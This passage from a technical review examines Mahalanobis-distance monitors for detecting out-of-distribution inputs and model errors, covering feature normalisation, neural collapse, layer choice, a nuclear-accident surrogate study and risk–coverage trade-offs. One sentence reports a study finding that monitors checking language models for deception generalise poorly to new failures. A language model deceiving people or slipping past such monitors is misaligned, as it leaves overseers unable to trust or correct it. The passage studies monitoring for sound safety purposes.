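| Relative | 37.2 | 26.9 | 32.5 |
| Mahalanobis++ (β = 1) | 36.0 | 28.2 | 27.8 |
| β chosen from m and s | 35.3 | 25.3 | 26.4 |

Normalising to length 1 helped CLIP a lot but made ViT-L worse. The chosen β avoided the loss on ViT-L and beat Mahalanobis++ on nine of the 12 networks, though by less than a point on average. The reasoning behind the rule is less convincing than its results. Across networks, a low m|s| went with good detection, but within a single network m|s| usually peaks as β varies, and the rule picks the β at that peak. Janiak and colleagues acknowledge that a pattern across networks may not hold as β varies within one.

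### Using the distances to the other classes

D keeps only the distance to the nearest class. An ordinary photograph of a dog lies near the mean for dogs and far from all the others, while a strange image may be moderately far from everything. Kim and Yoon use this difference in MahaVar. If d_c is the squared distance to class c after normalisation, their score, with the sign arranged so that larger means stranger, is

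s = min over c of d_c − α · (variance of d₁, …, d_C).

If one class is at squared distance u and the other C − 1 are all at v, the variance is (C − 1)(v − u)²/C². With ten classes, u = 10 and v = 50, the variance is 144. A second input with the same nearest distance of 10 but v = 40 has a variance of 81. With α = 0.1 the scores are −4.4 and 1.9, so MahaVar gives different scores to two inputs that D ranks as equal.

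The method relies on *neural collapse*, in which, late in training, the features of each class shrink towards their mean and the class means become equally far apart. Kim and Yoon prove, for Euclidean distance, that the variance for an in-distribution input then approaches (C − 1)K⁴/C², where K is the distance between two class means. They also prove that this variance exceeds the variance for any OOD input whose direction is far enough from that of every class mean.

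A thousand equally spaced means need at least 999 dimensions, and ViT-B has only 768. The improvement in AUROC over Mahalanobis++ was indeed smaller there, at 0.3 points, than on the other two ImageNet networks, where it was 1.2. These are the FPR95 figures in per cent, averaged over the OOD test sets:

| Distance | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet, three networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest class mean | 66.5 | 90.7 | 62.9 |
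| Mahalanobis++ | 49.6 | 70.3 | 47.4 |
| MahaVar | 45.6 | 68.0 | 44.7 |

Normalisation accounts for most of the improvement. The variance alone is a poor score, with an AUROC of 59.9 per cent on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, a score computed from the network's final outputs did better than MahaVar, with an FPR95 of 39.8 per cent.

Kim and Yoon tuned α on a validation set of OOD images, which an engineer may not have. A version that uses a ratio and has no α did about as well on ResNet-50, with an FPR95 of 40.0 per cent against 41.3 with tuning. This suggests the gain doesn't depend on tuning, at least for that network.

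### The same distance on different networks

Changing the network can matter more than changing the distance formula. In the ImageNet tests of Janiak and colleagues, the plain nearest-class distance had an FPR95 of 25.3 per cent on the best of the 12 networks and 45.7 on the worst, a ViT trained only on ImageNet. A ViT first trained on a larger collection scored 35.7. Revising the formula improved the average by about two points. Classification accuracy did not predict how well a network detected OOD images, since networks more than 10 points apart in accuracy often did about equally well.

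Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, applied the plain distance to a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and got an average AUROC of 67.9 per cent. Kim and Yoon got 88.1 per cent with the same architecture and training images. The OOD images differed, which may explain part of the gap, but a nearest-neighbour score on Ray's network reached 89.7 per cent, so the features contained information that the distance did not capture.

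Ray's main claim is that tighter classes make detection worse. He trained one network with *centre loss*, an extra penalty on the distance between each feature vector and its class mean, and one without. The AUROC was 93.7 per cent with the penalty and 94.8 without it. This is weak evidence because each figure comes from a single training run, and over five runs with the penalty the AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.85 points. If both versions vary that much, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 1.2 points, which is as large as the reported effect. The experiment also didn't test the distance alone. The score came from a small network that combined the distance with two other signals and had trained on OOD images, including house numbers from the same source as one of the test sets.

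Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier looked for a link between a network's features and the OOD scores that work best on it. They trained convolutional networks and transformers on four image datasets and sorted the OOD images into near, middle and far groups by their similarity to the training images. On the convolutional networks, scores based on the margin between classes did best on near images, and scores based on the geometry of the features became more competitive as the images became less similar to the training images. On the transformers, most of the leading scores measured how much of a feature vector is lost when it is rebuilt from a few main directions.

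They then tried to predict which scores would do well using only eight measures of neural collapse. A model fitted to one type of convolutional network (VGG-13) produced a shortlist of scores for each network of another type (ResNet-18). The best score on the shortlist came 55 to 80 per cent closer to the best available score than the strongest single choice did. This comparison favours the shortlist, because an engineer without OOD data would not know which score on it is best. Their measure of performance also counts wrong answers on ordinary inputs, so the results only partly reflect OOD detection.

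### When training has removed the signal

If a network gives two inputs the same feature vector, no choice of distance, normalisation or cutoff can separate them, because every score computed from that vector is the same for both. But networks seldom erase a difference between inputs completely, and Yang and colleagues ask what happens when a difference is almost erased.

Some networks are trained only on images from one domain, such as microscope slides of colon tissue. The network has to tell types of tissue apart, but recording that an image is a slide doesn't help, since every training image is one. Training therefore tends to leave variation only in the directions that separate the C classes, of which there are at most C − 1. A photograph of a street may then differ from a slide mainly in directions that the network has suppressed.

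Their theorem has two conditions:

- Outside the class directions, the average squared length of the feature vector is at most τ². The proof needs this for OOD inputs as well as in-distribution ones.
- Within the class directions, in-distribution and OOD features differ by at most ε.

The nearest-neighbour distances for in-distribution inputs and those for OOD inputs therefore differ by at most about ε + 4τ² in Wasserstein distance. This is the average amount by which the values in one set would have to shift to reproduce the other.

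The bound is wrong as printed, because the τ² comes from a lemma about squared distances, while the score is an unsquared distance. If the in-distribution features lie densely along a line, and the OOD features have the same spread but lie 0.1 to one side, then ε is 0 and τ is 0.1. The bound is then 0.04, but the scores differ by 0.1. A bound proportional to τ would be correct and would still shrink to zero as τ does.

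The same example shows a larger gap in the argument. The theorem limits the size of the difference between in-distribution and OOD scores, but detection depends on how the scores rank. In-distribution inputs score near 0 and OOD inputs score near 0.1, so a cutoff of 0.05 separates them perfectly. A small difference makes detection fail only if the in-distribution scores vary by more than that difference.

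The theorem also covers only Euclidean nearest-neighbour distances. Mahalanobis distance divides by the variance in each direction, so it can magnify deviations in the directions that training has suppressed. Yang and colleagues argue informally that shrinkage limits this effect, because it adds a constant λ to every variance, so a suppressed direction contributes at most its squared deviation divided by λ. The limit is looser when λ is smaller. A deviation of 0.1 can contribute up to 1 if λ is 0.01, but up to 1,000 if λ is 0.00001, the value that Ray uses.

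Their own experiments are a test of how far the argument reaches. They trained ResNet-50 on eight single-domain datasets and measured the collapse by the *effective rank*, exp(−Σ qᵢ log qᵢ), where qᵢ is the share of the total variance along the i-th rotated axis. If the variance is spread equally over k directions, the effective rank is k. A value close to the number of classes indicates severe collapse. The last two columns have the FPR95 in per cent for images from other domains, here meaning the share of in-distribution images rejected when the cutoff catches 95 per cent of the OOD ones:

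| Training images | Number | Effective rank ÷ classes | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon tissue | 46,650 | 0.86 | 12.7 | 13.3 |
| Clothing | 31,500 | 0.88 | 6.3 | 14.9 |
| Food | 50,250 | 0.97 | 52.2 | 62.8 |
| Kidney tissue | 108,060 | 1.06 | 3.7 | 31.5 |
| Yoga poses | 2,307 | 1.13 | 30.2 | 33.9 |
| Satellite images | 14,625 | 1.15 | 13.7 | 31.4 |
| Waste | 2,310 | 13.2 | 14.5 | 31.8 |
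| Rocks | 1,245 | 61.6 | 46.5 | 60.4 |

Collapse does not seem to be the main cause of failure, since the first six rows would then be the worst. Kidney tissue has severe collapse but the lowest Mahalanobis figure in the table, while rocks have the least collapse and the second highest figure. The rock dataset has only 1,245 images for 2,048 features, so a shortage of data for the covariance matrix may explain its result.

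In the kidney row, the Mahalanobis distance also picks up a signal that the nearest-neighbour distance mostly misses. Training had weakened this signal but not removed it. Yang and colleagues report that in 28 of 30 training runs on the six collapsed datasets, OOD images had more of their feature vector outside the class directions than in-distribution images did.

New classes within the same domain provide stronger evidence of lost features. The team left some types of kidney tissue out of training and tried to detect them as OOD. To catch 95 per cent of these images, the Mahalanobis distance had to reject 91 per cent of the in-distribution images, compared with 95 per cent for a random score. With the same network and score, catching 95 per cent of images from other domains meant rejecting only 3.7 per cent of the in-distribution images. The network may never have learned the features that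 would identify a new type of tissue, since it didn't need them to predict the training labels.

Better features can help where a better formula can't. Yang and colleagues used DINOv2, a network trained on varied images without labels, as a teacher. They removed from its features the directions that separate the classes, and trained a ResNet-50 to predict the remainder as well as the labels. With the Mahalanobis distance, the FPR95 for other domains fell from 12.7 to 0.7 per cent on colon tissue and from 46.5 to 33.9 on rocks, but rose from 14.5 to 17.9 on waste. Averaged over the eight datasets, these results fall from 22.5 to 15.6 per cent. (The paper's summary table has a larger fall, from 25.6 to 13.9, which its detailed results don't reproduce.)

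Without further training, DINOv2's features worked very well for detecting images from other domains, with an FPR95 of 1.1 per cent, but failed for new classes within a domain, where the FPR95 was 81 per cent.

### Which layer to measure

Earlier layers may keep information that training removes from the last ones, since each layer computes its output from the one before. Early layers respond to texture and colour, and later ones to the kind of object in the picture. A blurred lens might therefore be easiest to detect in the early layers, and an unknown object in the later ones.

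In *On the Use of Mahalanobis Distance for Out-of-Distribution Detection with Neural Networks for Medical Imaging* (2023), Harry Anthony and Konstantinos Kamnitsas tested whether one layer is best for detecting every kind of out-of-distribution input. They added artificial marks to medical images, measured the Mahalanobis distance at different depths of the network, and found that the best layer varied with the type of mark. They checked this finding on real chest X-rays by training networks on patients without implanted devices and testing them on patients with pacemakers.

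Ray's experiment found a small difference in the same direction. Combining features from an early and a late layer gave an AUROC of 93.7 per cent, compared with 92.7 for the late layer alone, again from single runs. Most of the difference came from the house numbers, which differ from CIFAR-10 photographs in texture as well as subject.

Anthony and Kamnitsas recommend separate detectors at different depths instead of one weighted sum. In a sum, ordinary distances at the other layers can mask a large distance at one layer, and choosing the weights requires examples of the faults. Separate detectors avoid both problems, but their false rejections add up, as they do with separate ranges for each feature. An engineer who wants a 1 per cent false rejection rate overall therefore has to give each detector a looser cutoff.

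## Does a large distance mean that the model is wrong?

A large distance means that an input is unusual, but the model may still handle it correctly. It can also fail on an input with a small distance. If "near" means within the cutoff and "far" means beyond it, there are four cases:

- Near and correct: a network that tells cats from dogs receives an ordinary photograph of a cat and recognises it. The monitor accepts the output.
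- Far and wrong: the same network receives a photograph of a horse. It can only answer "cat" or "dog", so rejecting the output prevents an error.
- Far and correct: a landing camera films a runway with an eagle in one corner of the picture, an example from Valentin (2022), in *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications*. No training image contains an eagle, but the network should still find the runway. If the monitor rejects the image, the system loses availability and gains nothing.
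- Near and wrong: a network trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 receives photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of them. *TERMon* (2026) applied the Mahalanobis distance to eight features of such a network's behaviour. With a cutoff that falsely rejected 1 per cent of ordinary images, the monitor rejected only 4.9 per cent of the house numbers, because some difficult but ordinary images give similar values.

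### When filtering by distance helps

Rejecting distant inputs raises accuracy on the accepted inputs only if the model is wrong more often on the distant ones. In the earlier example of 1,000 frames, accuracy rose from 90 to 96.5 per cent because 70 of the 150 rejected frames were errors. If errors were equally common at all distances, only 15 of the rejected frames would be errors, and accuracy would stay at 90 per cent even though the system would be unavailable for 15 per cent of frames. If only 5 of them were errors, accuracy would fall to 88.8 per cent.

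Rejecting distant inputs can lower accuracy on the rest, even if the engineer knows the mean and covariance exactly. Suppose a classifier uses one feature to separate two equally common Gaussian classes, with means of −1 and 1 and a standard deviation of 1. It picks the class with the nearer mean, and the distance is measured from that mean. The classifier mislabels half of the inputs at 0, where the distance is 1, but only one in 3,000 at 4, where the distance is 3. A monitor with a cutoff of 2 rejects 2.3 per cent of inputs, nearly all of which the classifier labels correctly, so accuracy falls from 84.1 per cent on all inputs to 83.8 per cent on those that remain.

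Every input in this example is in-distribution, and the errors occur because the classes overlap. Distance can help detect errors caused by unfamiliar inputs if the features still reflect what is unfamiliar about them.

### The argument for detecting errors instead

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that OOD detection is the wrong goal. They say a monitor should stop wrong outputs, so engineers should judge it by how many wrong outputs it stops and how many correct ones it lets through.

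They define the *scope* of a model f as the set of inputs on which it is correct:

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)},

where Ω(x) is the true answer. Any other input is *out-of-model-scope*. Retraining a model changes its scope, whereas the in-distribution set depends only on the task and the training data. (*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) uses the same term differently, for inputs that lack the internal features on which a network's prediction relies.)

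An engineer can test the same Mahalanobis distance either on how well it finds OOD inputs or on how well it finds the model's errors, which is the standard used in out-of-model-scope detection.

One reason to prefer errors is that nobody can say exactly where a distribution ends. Guérin and colleagues brightened CIFAR-10 photographs in steps and gave them to a ResNet-34. At a brightness factor of 2, accuracy dropped by about 13 per cent but was still above 80 per cent. It is unclear whether photographs brightened this much are OOD, but if they have labels, anyone can check which outputs are wrong.

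Even a precise boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs would not show when the model is wrong, because a model can be right about some inputs outside the boundary and wrong about some inside it.

### What a perfect OOD detector misses

Guérin and colleagues tested how much this matters with networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and images of house numbers. They paired each dataset with nine sets of OOD images. Three had classes the networks weren't trained on, three had altered brightness, sharpness or resolution, and three had changes meant to cause errors. They used two network designs, for a total of 54 test scenarios.

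They knew the source of every image, so they could simulate a perfect OOD detector and count how many of the network's errors it caught. In the 18 scenarios with unknown classes, the median share of errors caught was below 93 per cent. The detector missed more errors in the other scenarios, where it also rejected many images that the network had classified correctly.

These percentages depend on how many OOD images the test contains. For example, a network that misclassifies 8 per cent of 10,000 ordinary images makes 800 errors. If the test also has 10,000 images of unknown classes, all of which the network gets wrong, a perfect OOD detector catches 10,000 of 10,800 errors, or 92.6 per cent. With only 100 such images, it catches 100 of 900 errors, or 11 per cent. If OOD inputs are rare in service, even a perfect detector could miss most of a model's errors.

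Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors, including the Mahalanobis distance on the last layer before classification. The ranking depended on whether the monitors were judged on catching the networks' errors or on catching OOD images. Outside-the-Box, which accepts features that fall within boxes drawn around the training features, caught the largest share of errors but not of OOD images. The other five monitors used the best cutoff for each test, which an engineer could not know beforehand.

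*Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites recent studies in which methods optimised for OOD detection were generally not the best at detecting a model's failures.

### Fitting the monitor only on correct outputs

If the aim is to detect the model's errors, training inputs that it misclassifies are poor examples of what to accept. The ResNet-34 misclassified 127 of its 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. When Guérin and colleagues plotted the features of four classes in two dimensions, the misclassified images were clear outliers.

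They therefore recommend leaving such images out when fitting the monitor. When they tested this on Outside-the-Box across the 54 scenarios, the average share of errors caught rose from 75 to 77 per cent. The share of rejected outputs that were wrong fell by a small but statistically significant amount, and still rounded to 68 per cent.

They did not test the change on the Mahalanobis distance, where the benefit may be smaller. A box must expand to include even one outlier, but a covariance matrix averages over all the images. Even if all 127 images lay ten standard deviations from the mean in the same direction, they would raise the variance in that direction by only about a quarter. A cutoff at a training-set quantile would not move much either. If the distances stay fixed, removing 127 outliers lowers a 99 per cent cutoff to the original 98.75 per cent quantile.

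### Defining out-of-distribution by performance

Another way to reconcile the two goals is to call a set of images OOD if the model's accuracy on it falls below a level the user chooses, as Guérin and colleagues suggest. The photographs at brightness factor 2 are then in-distribution if the level is 80 per cent and OOD if it is 90 per cent. This definition could help engineers detect a drop in accuracy over time, but it applies only to sets, so a monitor can't use it to decide whether to reject a single frame.

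Valentin defines a single input as in-distribution if it has a true answer, the model's estimate of its own uncertainty is very likely to be reliable, and retrained versions of the model give similar outputs. The retrained versions might use different random starting values, training samples or architectures. The runway with the eagle would probably be in-distribution by this definition, although no training image looked like it.

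However, agreement between models doesn't prove that they are right. Valentin notes that linear models fitted to the same data tend to agree even far from that data, where they may all be wrong.

### The reply in favour of distance

A defender of OOD detection can accept these results and still object that Guérin and colleagues could only count errors on images they had already collected and labelled. Engineers can collect examples of a fault they foresee, but they would normally add those examples to the training data, as Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*. A monitor is mainly meant to handle hazards that nobody foresaw, and nobody can sample the model's errors on those in advance.

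The distance can still respond to such inputs because fitting it requires no examples of errors. A monitor trained to recognise errors may fail on errors unlike those in its training data. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) found that classifiers that check language models for behaviour such as deception generalised poorly to new kinds of failure, and that OOD detectors caught some failures the classifiers missed. Combining a classifier with an OOD detector worked better than using a larger classifier.

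A correct output on an unfamiliar input may also be luck, since a network that guesses among ten classes is right one time in ten. Under the out-of-model-scope standard, a monitor that rejects such a lucky guess has made a mistake, even though nobody had reason to trust the guess. Valentin likewise argues that an input should not count as in-distribution if only one model, with one exact set of parameters, handles it well.

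The reply has limits. If every retrained network finds the runway with the eagle, luck is an unlikely explanation. *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026) also notes that engineers can often collect examples of failure during training, so they can sample some errors.

Dario and colleagues, who include Guérin, now treat the two kinds of monitor as complementary. They would class a distance computed from image properties, such as DLR's, as an OOD monitor, and one computed from a network's internal features as an out-of-model-scope monitor. An unusual internal feature vector can mean that the image is unusual or that the network has processed an ordinary one incorrectly, so they judge out-of-model-scope monitors by the network errors these monitors catch.

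### Which parts of the dispute are empirical?

Engineers can measure whether a particular system makes more errors as distance increases and how many errors occur within the cutoff. They can retrain the model to see whether it still gets the same distant inputs right. They can also leave one kind of fault out when tuning an error detector and then test the detector on that fault.

No experiment can measure how often a system will meet hazards that nobody has thought of. Deciding whether to use an output is partly a value judgment if the output is probably correct but nobody has good grounds to trust it. The decision depends on how much harm an error would do and how good the fallback is.

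### A test on simulated nuclear accidents

In *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling*, Jeong, Khanal and colleagues (2026) measured how a model's error relates to distance. They trained a neural network to imitate MAAP, a physics program that engineers use to study severe reactor accidents but that is too slow for some uses. The simulations all covered one type of accident, a total loss of component cooling water, in one reactor design. The team used 9,900 of them for development and kept 1,100 for testing.

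The network predicts ten variables:

- the pressures in the primary cooling system, pressuriser, steam generator and containment building
- the water levels in the reactor vessel, pressuriser and steam generator
- the temperatures of the pipes that carry water into and out of the reactor, and the highest temperature at the core exit.

The model also receives ten on/off signals that record which safety systems are running and what the operators have done. The distance does not include these signals.

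The network starts with ten states from MAAP, 15 minutes apart, and predicts the next one. It then uses its own predictions as inputs until it reaches the end of a 72-hour accident, after 279 predictions. Small errors can build up over such a *rollout*.

Jeong and colleagues estimated the mean and covariance of the ten variables from the 2.87 million states in the development simulations. They computed the Mahalanobis distance D_t of each predicted state and averaged it over the rollout:

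d = (D₁ + D₂ + … + D_T) / T, with T = 279.

This distance measures how unusual the network's output is, while most of the monitors described so far check its input or internal features. It can be computed before anyone runs MAAP for comparison.

A rollout counted as a failure if its total squared error was larger than that of always predicting each variable's average. With the main version of the network, 35 of the 1,100 test rollouts failed. The average distance separated failed rollouts from successful ones with an AUC of 89.5 per cent.

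They set the cutoff at 2.25, the 40 per cent quantile of the distances in a calibration set made up of half the test simulations. On the other 550 simulations, the monitor accepted 202 rollouts, none of which had failed, and sent the remaining 348 to MAAP, including all 18 failures. A random choice of 202 rollouts would have included six or seven failures on average. But 330 of the 348 rejected rollouts, or 95 per cent, had not failed.

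The result was weaker under an engineering standard. A rollout violated this standard if it missed the peak core-exit temperature by more than 100 kelvin. It also did so if it put the time when that temperature reached 1,477 kelvin more than an hour off, or was wrong about whether it got that high at all. The four cases for the same 550 rollouts are:

| Standard | Near, correct | Near, wrong | Far, correct | Far, wrong |
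|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than a constant prediction | 202 | 0 | 330 | 18 |
| Core-exit temperature | 176 | 26 | 257 | 91 |

Under the temperature standard, filtering still reduced the share of rollouts in violation from 21 per cent to 13 per cent. However, the AUC was only 57.9 per cent, not much better than guessing. Across four training runs of the network, an average of 8.8 per cent of accepted rollouts violated the standard. A distance can therefore predict one kind of error well and another poorly.

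The study also supports taking correlations between variables into account. Jeong and colleagues computed how often the predicted variables fell outside their individual 1st-to-99th-percentile ranges in the training data. This share had a slightly negative rank correlation with a rollout's error (−0.15), compared with 0.58 for the Mahalanobis distance. The DLR flights provided no such comparison. In a check with the true MAAP states and a differently trained network, a nearest-neighbour distance had a higher correlation than the Mahalanobis distance (0.79 compared with 0.70).

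Jeong and colleagues warn that a small distance does not rule out a large error. A wrong rollout can consist entirely of familiar states, for example if the network predicts a typical accident but a different one is taking place. Averaging can also hide a short departure from the training data. If the distance is 2 for most of a rollout but 10 for two hours, the average is 2.23, just below the cutoff.

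None of the 202 accepted rollouts failed, but the team chose the 40 per cent quantile after comparing several rules on the same simulations, which makes the result weaker evidence of a low failure rate. If they had fixed the cutoff rule in advance, the result would put the failure rate below 1.5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. The more lenient rules they tried, based on the 90 and 92 per cent quantiles of the training distances, accepted between five and eight failures in each training run.

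The test simulations came from the same set as the development simulations, so the study shows that distance can predict errors on in-distribution inputs. It does not test the reply's main claim, that distance protects against unforeseen inputs. Jeong and colleagues describe the distance as a diagnostic within the training distribution, not as a calibrated OOD detector or a safety gate.

### Deliberate attacks

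An attacker can craft inputs that cause errors while their distance stays below the cutoff. Detection rates measured on accidental faults do not apply to such attacks, so engineers should not count a distance check as a security control. They need separate protection, such as limits on who can access the sensors and data links.

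## What does a stricter cutoff gain in accuracy and cost in availability?

A stricter cutoff raises accepted accuracy only if the inputs it newly rejects have a higher error rate than the inputs it keeps. For a cutoff t on the distance, let a(t) be the availability and E(t) the accepted error, which is 1 minus the accepted accuracy. Let e(t) be the error rate among inputs whose distance is almost exactly t.

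Of all inputs, the share that the monitor accepts and the component gets wrong is aE. If an engineer loosens the cutoff slightly, availability rises by a small amount da. The component is wrong on a share e of the newly accepted inputs, so aE grows by e·da. By the product rule, the same growth is a·dE + E·da. Setting the two equal and solving for the slope gives

dE/da = (e(t) − E(t)) / a(t).

When e(t) is larger than E(t), tightening the cutoff lowers both availability and the error rate on accepted inputs. When the two are equal, tightening lowers availability without changing that error rate. When e(t) is smaller, tightening raises the error rate, as in the earlier two-class example, where the most distant inputs were the easiest to classify.

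### A worked example with 10,000 inputs

Suppose engineers label 10,000 operating inputs and sort them by distance, and these distances have the same distribution as the training distances. A cutoff at the 90 per cent quantile of the training distances then gives an availability of 90 per cent.

| Distance | Inputs | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to the 90% quantile | 9,000 | 90 | 1% |
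| 90% to 95% | 500 | 25 | 5% |
| 95% to 99% | 400 | 40 | 10% |
| Beyond 99% | 100 | 30 | 30% |

Each cutoff rejects everything beyond it:

| Cutoff | Availability | Accepted accuracy | Errors stopped | Correct outputs lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98.15% | 0 | 0 |
| 99% quantile | 99% | 98.43% | 30 | 70 |
| 95% quantile | 95% | 98.79% | 70 | 430 |
| 90% quantile | 90% | 99.00% | 95 | 905 |

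The strictest cutoff stops 95 errors but loses 905 correct outputs. Each step toward it loses more correct outputs per error stopped than the one before. The first step loses 70 correct outputs to stop 30 errors, or about 2.3 per error. The second loses another 360 to stop 40 more errors (9 per error), and the third loses another 475 to stop 25 more (19 per error).

The formula gives the same pattern. With no cutoff, the next inputs to be rejected have an error rate e of 30 per cent and the accepted inputs have an error rate E of 1.85 per cent, so giving up one point of availability lowers E by about 0.28 points. At the 95 per cent quantile, e is 5 per cent and E is 1.21 per cent, so giving up one point lowers E by only (5 − 1.21)/95 ≈ 0.04 points.

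Accuracy still rises at the last step, even though the component is right on 95 per cent of the inputs that the monitor newly rejects, because their 5 per cent error rate is above the average for accepted inputs. If errors become steadily more common with distance, the error rate at the cutoff, e(t), is always above the average error rate of accepted inputs, E(t). Every stricter cutoff then improves accepted accuracy, so accuracy alone gives no reason to stop tightening.

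An engineer can check whether the last step helps by looking only at the 500 inputs between the two cutoffs, since both monitors accept the same 9,000 others. The 25 errors among those 500 give an estimated error rate of 5 per cent, with a standard error of about 1 point, so the rate is clearly above 1.21 per cent. With only 1,000 labelled inputs in total, there would be 50 inputs between the cutoffs and two or three errors, too few to tell whether the step helps.

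### Risk–coverage curves

Research on models that may decline to answer uses the term *coverage* for availability and *selective risk* for the error rate on accepted inputs. A *risk–coverage curve* plots selective risk against coverage for every possible cutoff. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes how to build the curve from n labelled inputs. The inputs are sorted by score, and for each i from 1 to n, the curve has a point with a coverage of i/n and a selective risk equal to the error rate of the first i inputs.

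If a model's outputs on five inputs, ordered from smallest to largest distance, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong, then the risk (the error rate among accepted inputs) is 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5 as the cutoff loosens to accept one more input at a time. Loosening the cutoff from three inputs to four improves accuracy because it adds a correct output. Real risk-coverage curves are also jagged at low coverage, where each point is calculated from only a few inputs.

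Two reference curves help in judging a monitor. If the monitor rejects inputs in random order, the curve is flat, on average, at the overall error rate. At the other extreme, a perfect monitor rejects every wrong output before any correct one. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, give the accuracy of such a monitor. If A₀ is the component's accuracy with no monitor, the best possible accepted accuracy at availability a is

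min(1, A₀/a).

In the worked example, A₀ is 98.15 per cent. At 99 per cent availability, a perfect monitor would reach 99.14 per cent accuracy, compared with 98.43 per cent for the Mahalanobis distance. At 95 or 90 per cent availability, a perfect monitor would accept no errors, while the distance still leaves error rates of 1.21 and 1.00 per cent, respectively.

Rabanser and Papernot trace this gap to several causes. The score may rank inputs badly, as Mahalanobis distance does when the model makes errors on inputs near the training mean. Some errors can't be predicted from the input because the same image could have more than one true answer. The model may be too simple for the task, the labelled sample may be small, or the data may have changed since training. Rescaling the distance can't improve the ranking, though better features might.

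We can also fix a target error rate and read the availability off the curve. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a paper on software that identifies molecules from mass spectra, compares scores by the coverage each achieves at a target risk. In the worked example, a target of at most 1.25 per cent error rules out a cutoff at the 99 per cent quantile and leaves an availability of 95 per cent.

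Many papers summarize the curve by the area under it, which is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that this gives too much weight to errors on the inputs that the score ranks as safest. With 10,000 inputs, an error on the nearest one affects the area about 14 times as much as an error on the 5,000th, because it counts at every coverage level, including those where only a handful of inputs remain.

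They propose replacing the selective risk with aE, the share of *all* inputs that the system accepts and gets wrong. An error on the nearest input then counts only twice as much as an error on the middle one. This changed the ranking of scores on five of their six datasets. The area under either curve is of limited use to an engineer protecting one system, because it averages over cutoffs nobody would choose, such as one that rejects 95 per cent of inputs.

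### Groups that lose accuracy

A stricter cutoff can raise average accuracy while lowering it for some inputs. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues found this in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), using monitors that reject low-confidence outputs. They used five datasets in which a misleading cue usually goes with the right answer. In one, a set of chest X-rays, patients with fluid around the lungs often have a chest tube, and a network can learn to look for the tube.

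Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the monitor rejected more inputs. Accuracy for the group with the lowest accuracy fell on a set of photographs labelled by hair colour, and both rose and fell on three other datasets. On the fifth, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, rejecting half the inputs raised accuracy from 65 to 75 per cent for the worst group and from 77 to 95 per cent for the second-worst.

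The slope formula holds for each group separately, with the group's own e, E and a. When a misleading cue makes a network confidently wrong, the errors are far from the cutoff, so the inputs that the monitor rejects first are classified correctly more often than the group's average. Jones and colleagues did not test the Mahalanobis distance, but it would have the same problem if a group's errors had small distances. When they trained networks to have similar accuracy on every group, stricter rejection improved accuracy in all the groups.

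### Safety Gain, Residual Hazard and Availability Cost

Accepted accuracy does not show how many errors the monitor stops or how many correct outputs it throws away. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed three measures that do. In their simplest form, each is a share of all inputs:

- *Safety Gain* (SG) is the share on which the component is wrong and the monitor rejects.
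- *Residual Hazard* (RH) is the share on which the component is wrong and the monitor accepts.
- *Availability Cost* (AC) is the share on which the component is right and the monitor rejects.

For the 10,000 inputs they are:

| Cutoff | Safety Gain | Residual Hazard | Availability Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.0185 | 0 |
| 99% quantile | 0.0030 | 0.0155 | 0.0070 |
| 95% quantile | 0.0070 | 0.0115 | 0.0430 |
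| 90% quantile | 0.0095 | 0.0090 | 0.0905 |

SG and RH always add up to the component's error rate without a monitor, here 0.0185. RH is the same quantity as aE. The other measures follow from these three:

availability = 1 − SG − AC, and accepted error = RH / (1 − SG − AC).

In this simple form, Availability Cost counts only the correct outputs that the monitor rejects, so it is smaller than the total loss of availability. At the strictest cutoff, availability falls by 0.1, of which 0.0905 is Availability Cost and 0.0095 is rejected errors. The difference is small here because the component is seldom wrong. If a component is wrong half the time, a monitor that rejects everything has an Availability Cost of 0.5.

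The general form replaces these counts with *returns*, scores for how safe the system stays and how much of its mission it completes after each decision. Safety Gain is the average safety return with the monitor minus the average without it. Availability Cost is the average mission return without the monitor minus the average with it.

The choice of form can change whether a monitor's Safety Gain exceeds its Availability Cost. Guerin and colleagues simulated a car that brakes when a neural network detects a pedestrian. A monitor also stopped the car if the picture had too little contrast or if detected objects appeared implausibly. They ran the same scene 53 times with faults such as smoke, glare and noise in the images. When they counted image by image, Safety Gain was 0.187 and Availability Cost was 0.065. When they counted collisions and driving time, Safety Gain was 0.075 and Availability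 Cost was 0.800.

Much of that rise occurs because the simulated car never moves again after a stop, so one rejection loses all the remaining frames. The simple form also assumes that rejecting a correct output does not reduce safety. That assumption failed in another of their tests, on emergency landing sites for drones, because a rejected site was sometimes the only safe one within reach.

### Driving scenes

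In *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2024) drew risk–coverage curves for the Mahalanobis distance. They used three existing networks that label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, pedestrian or one of 16 other classes. The networks were PSPNet and two versions of DeepLab, one built on a small network (MobileNet) and the other on a large one (ResNet-101). All three were trained on Cityscapes, a set of images from German and nearby cities.

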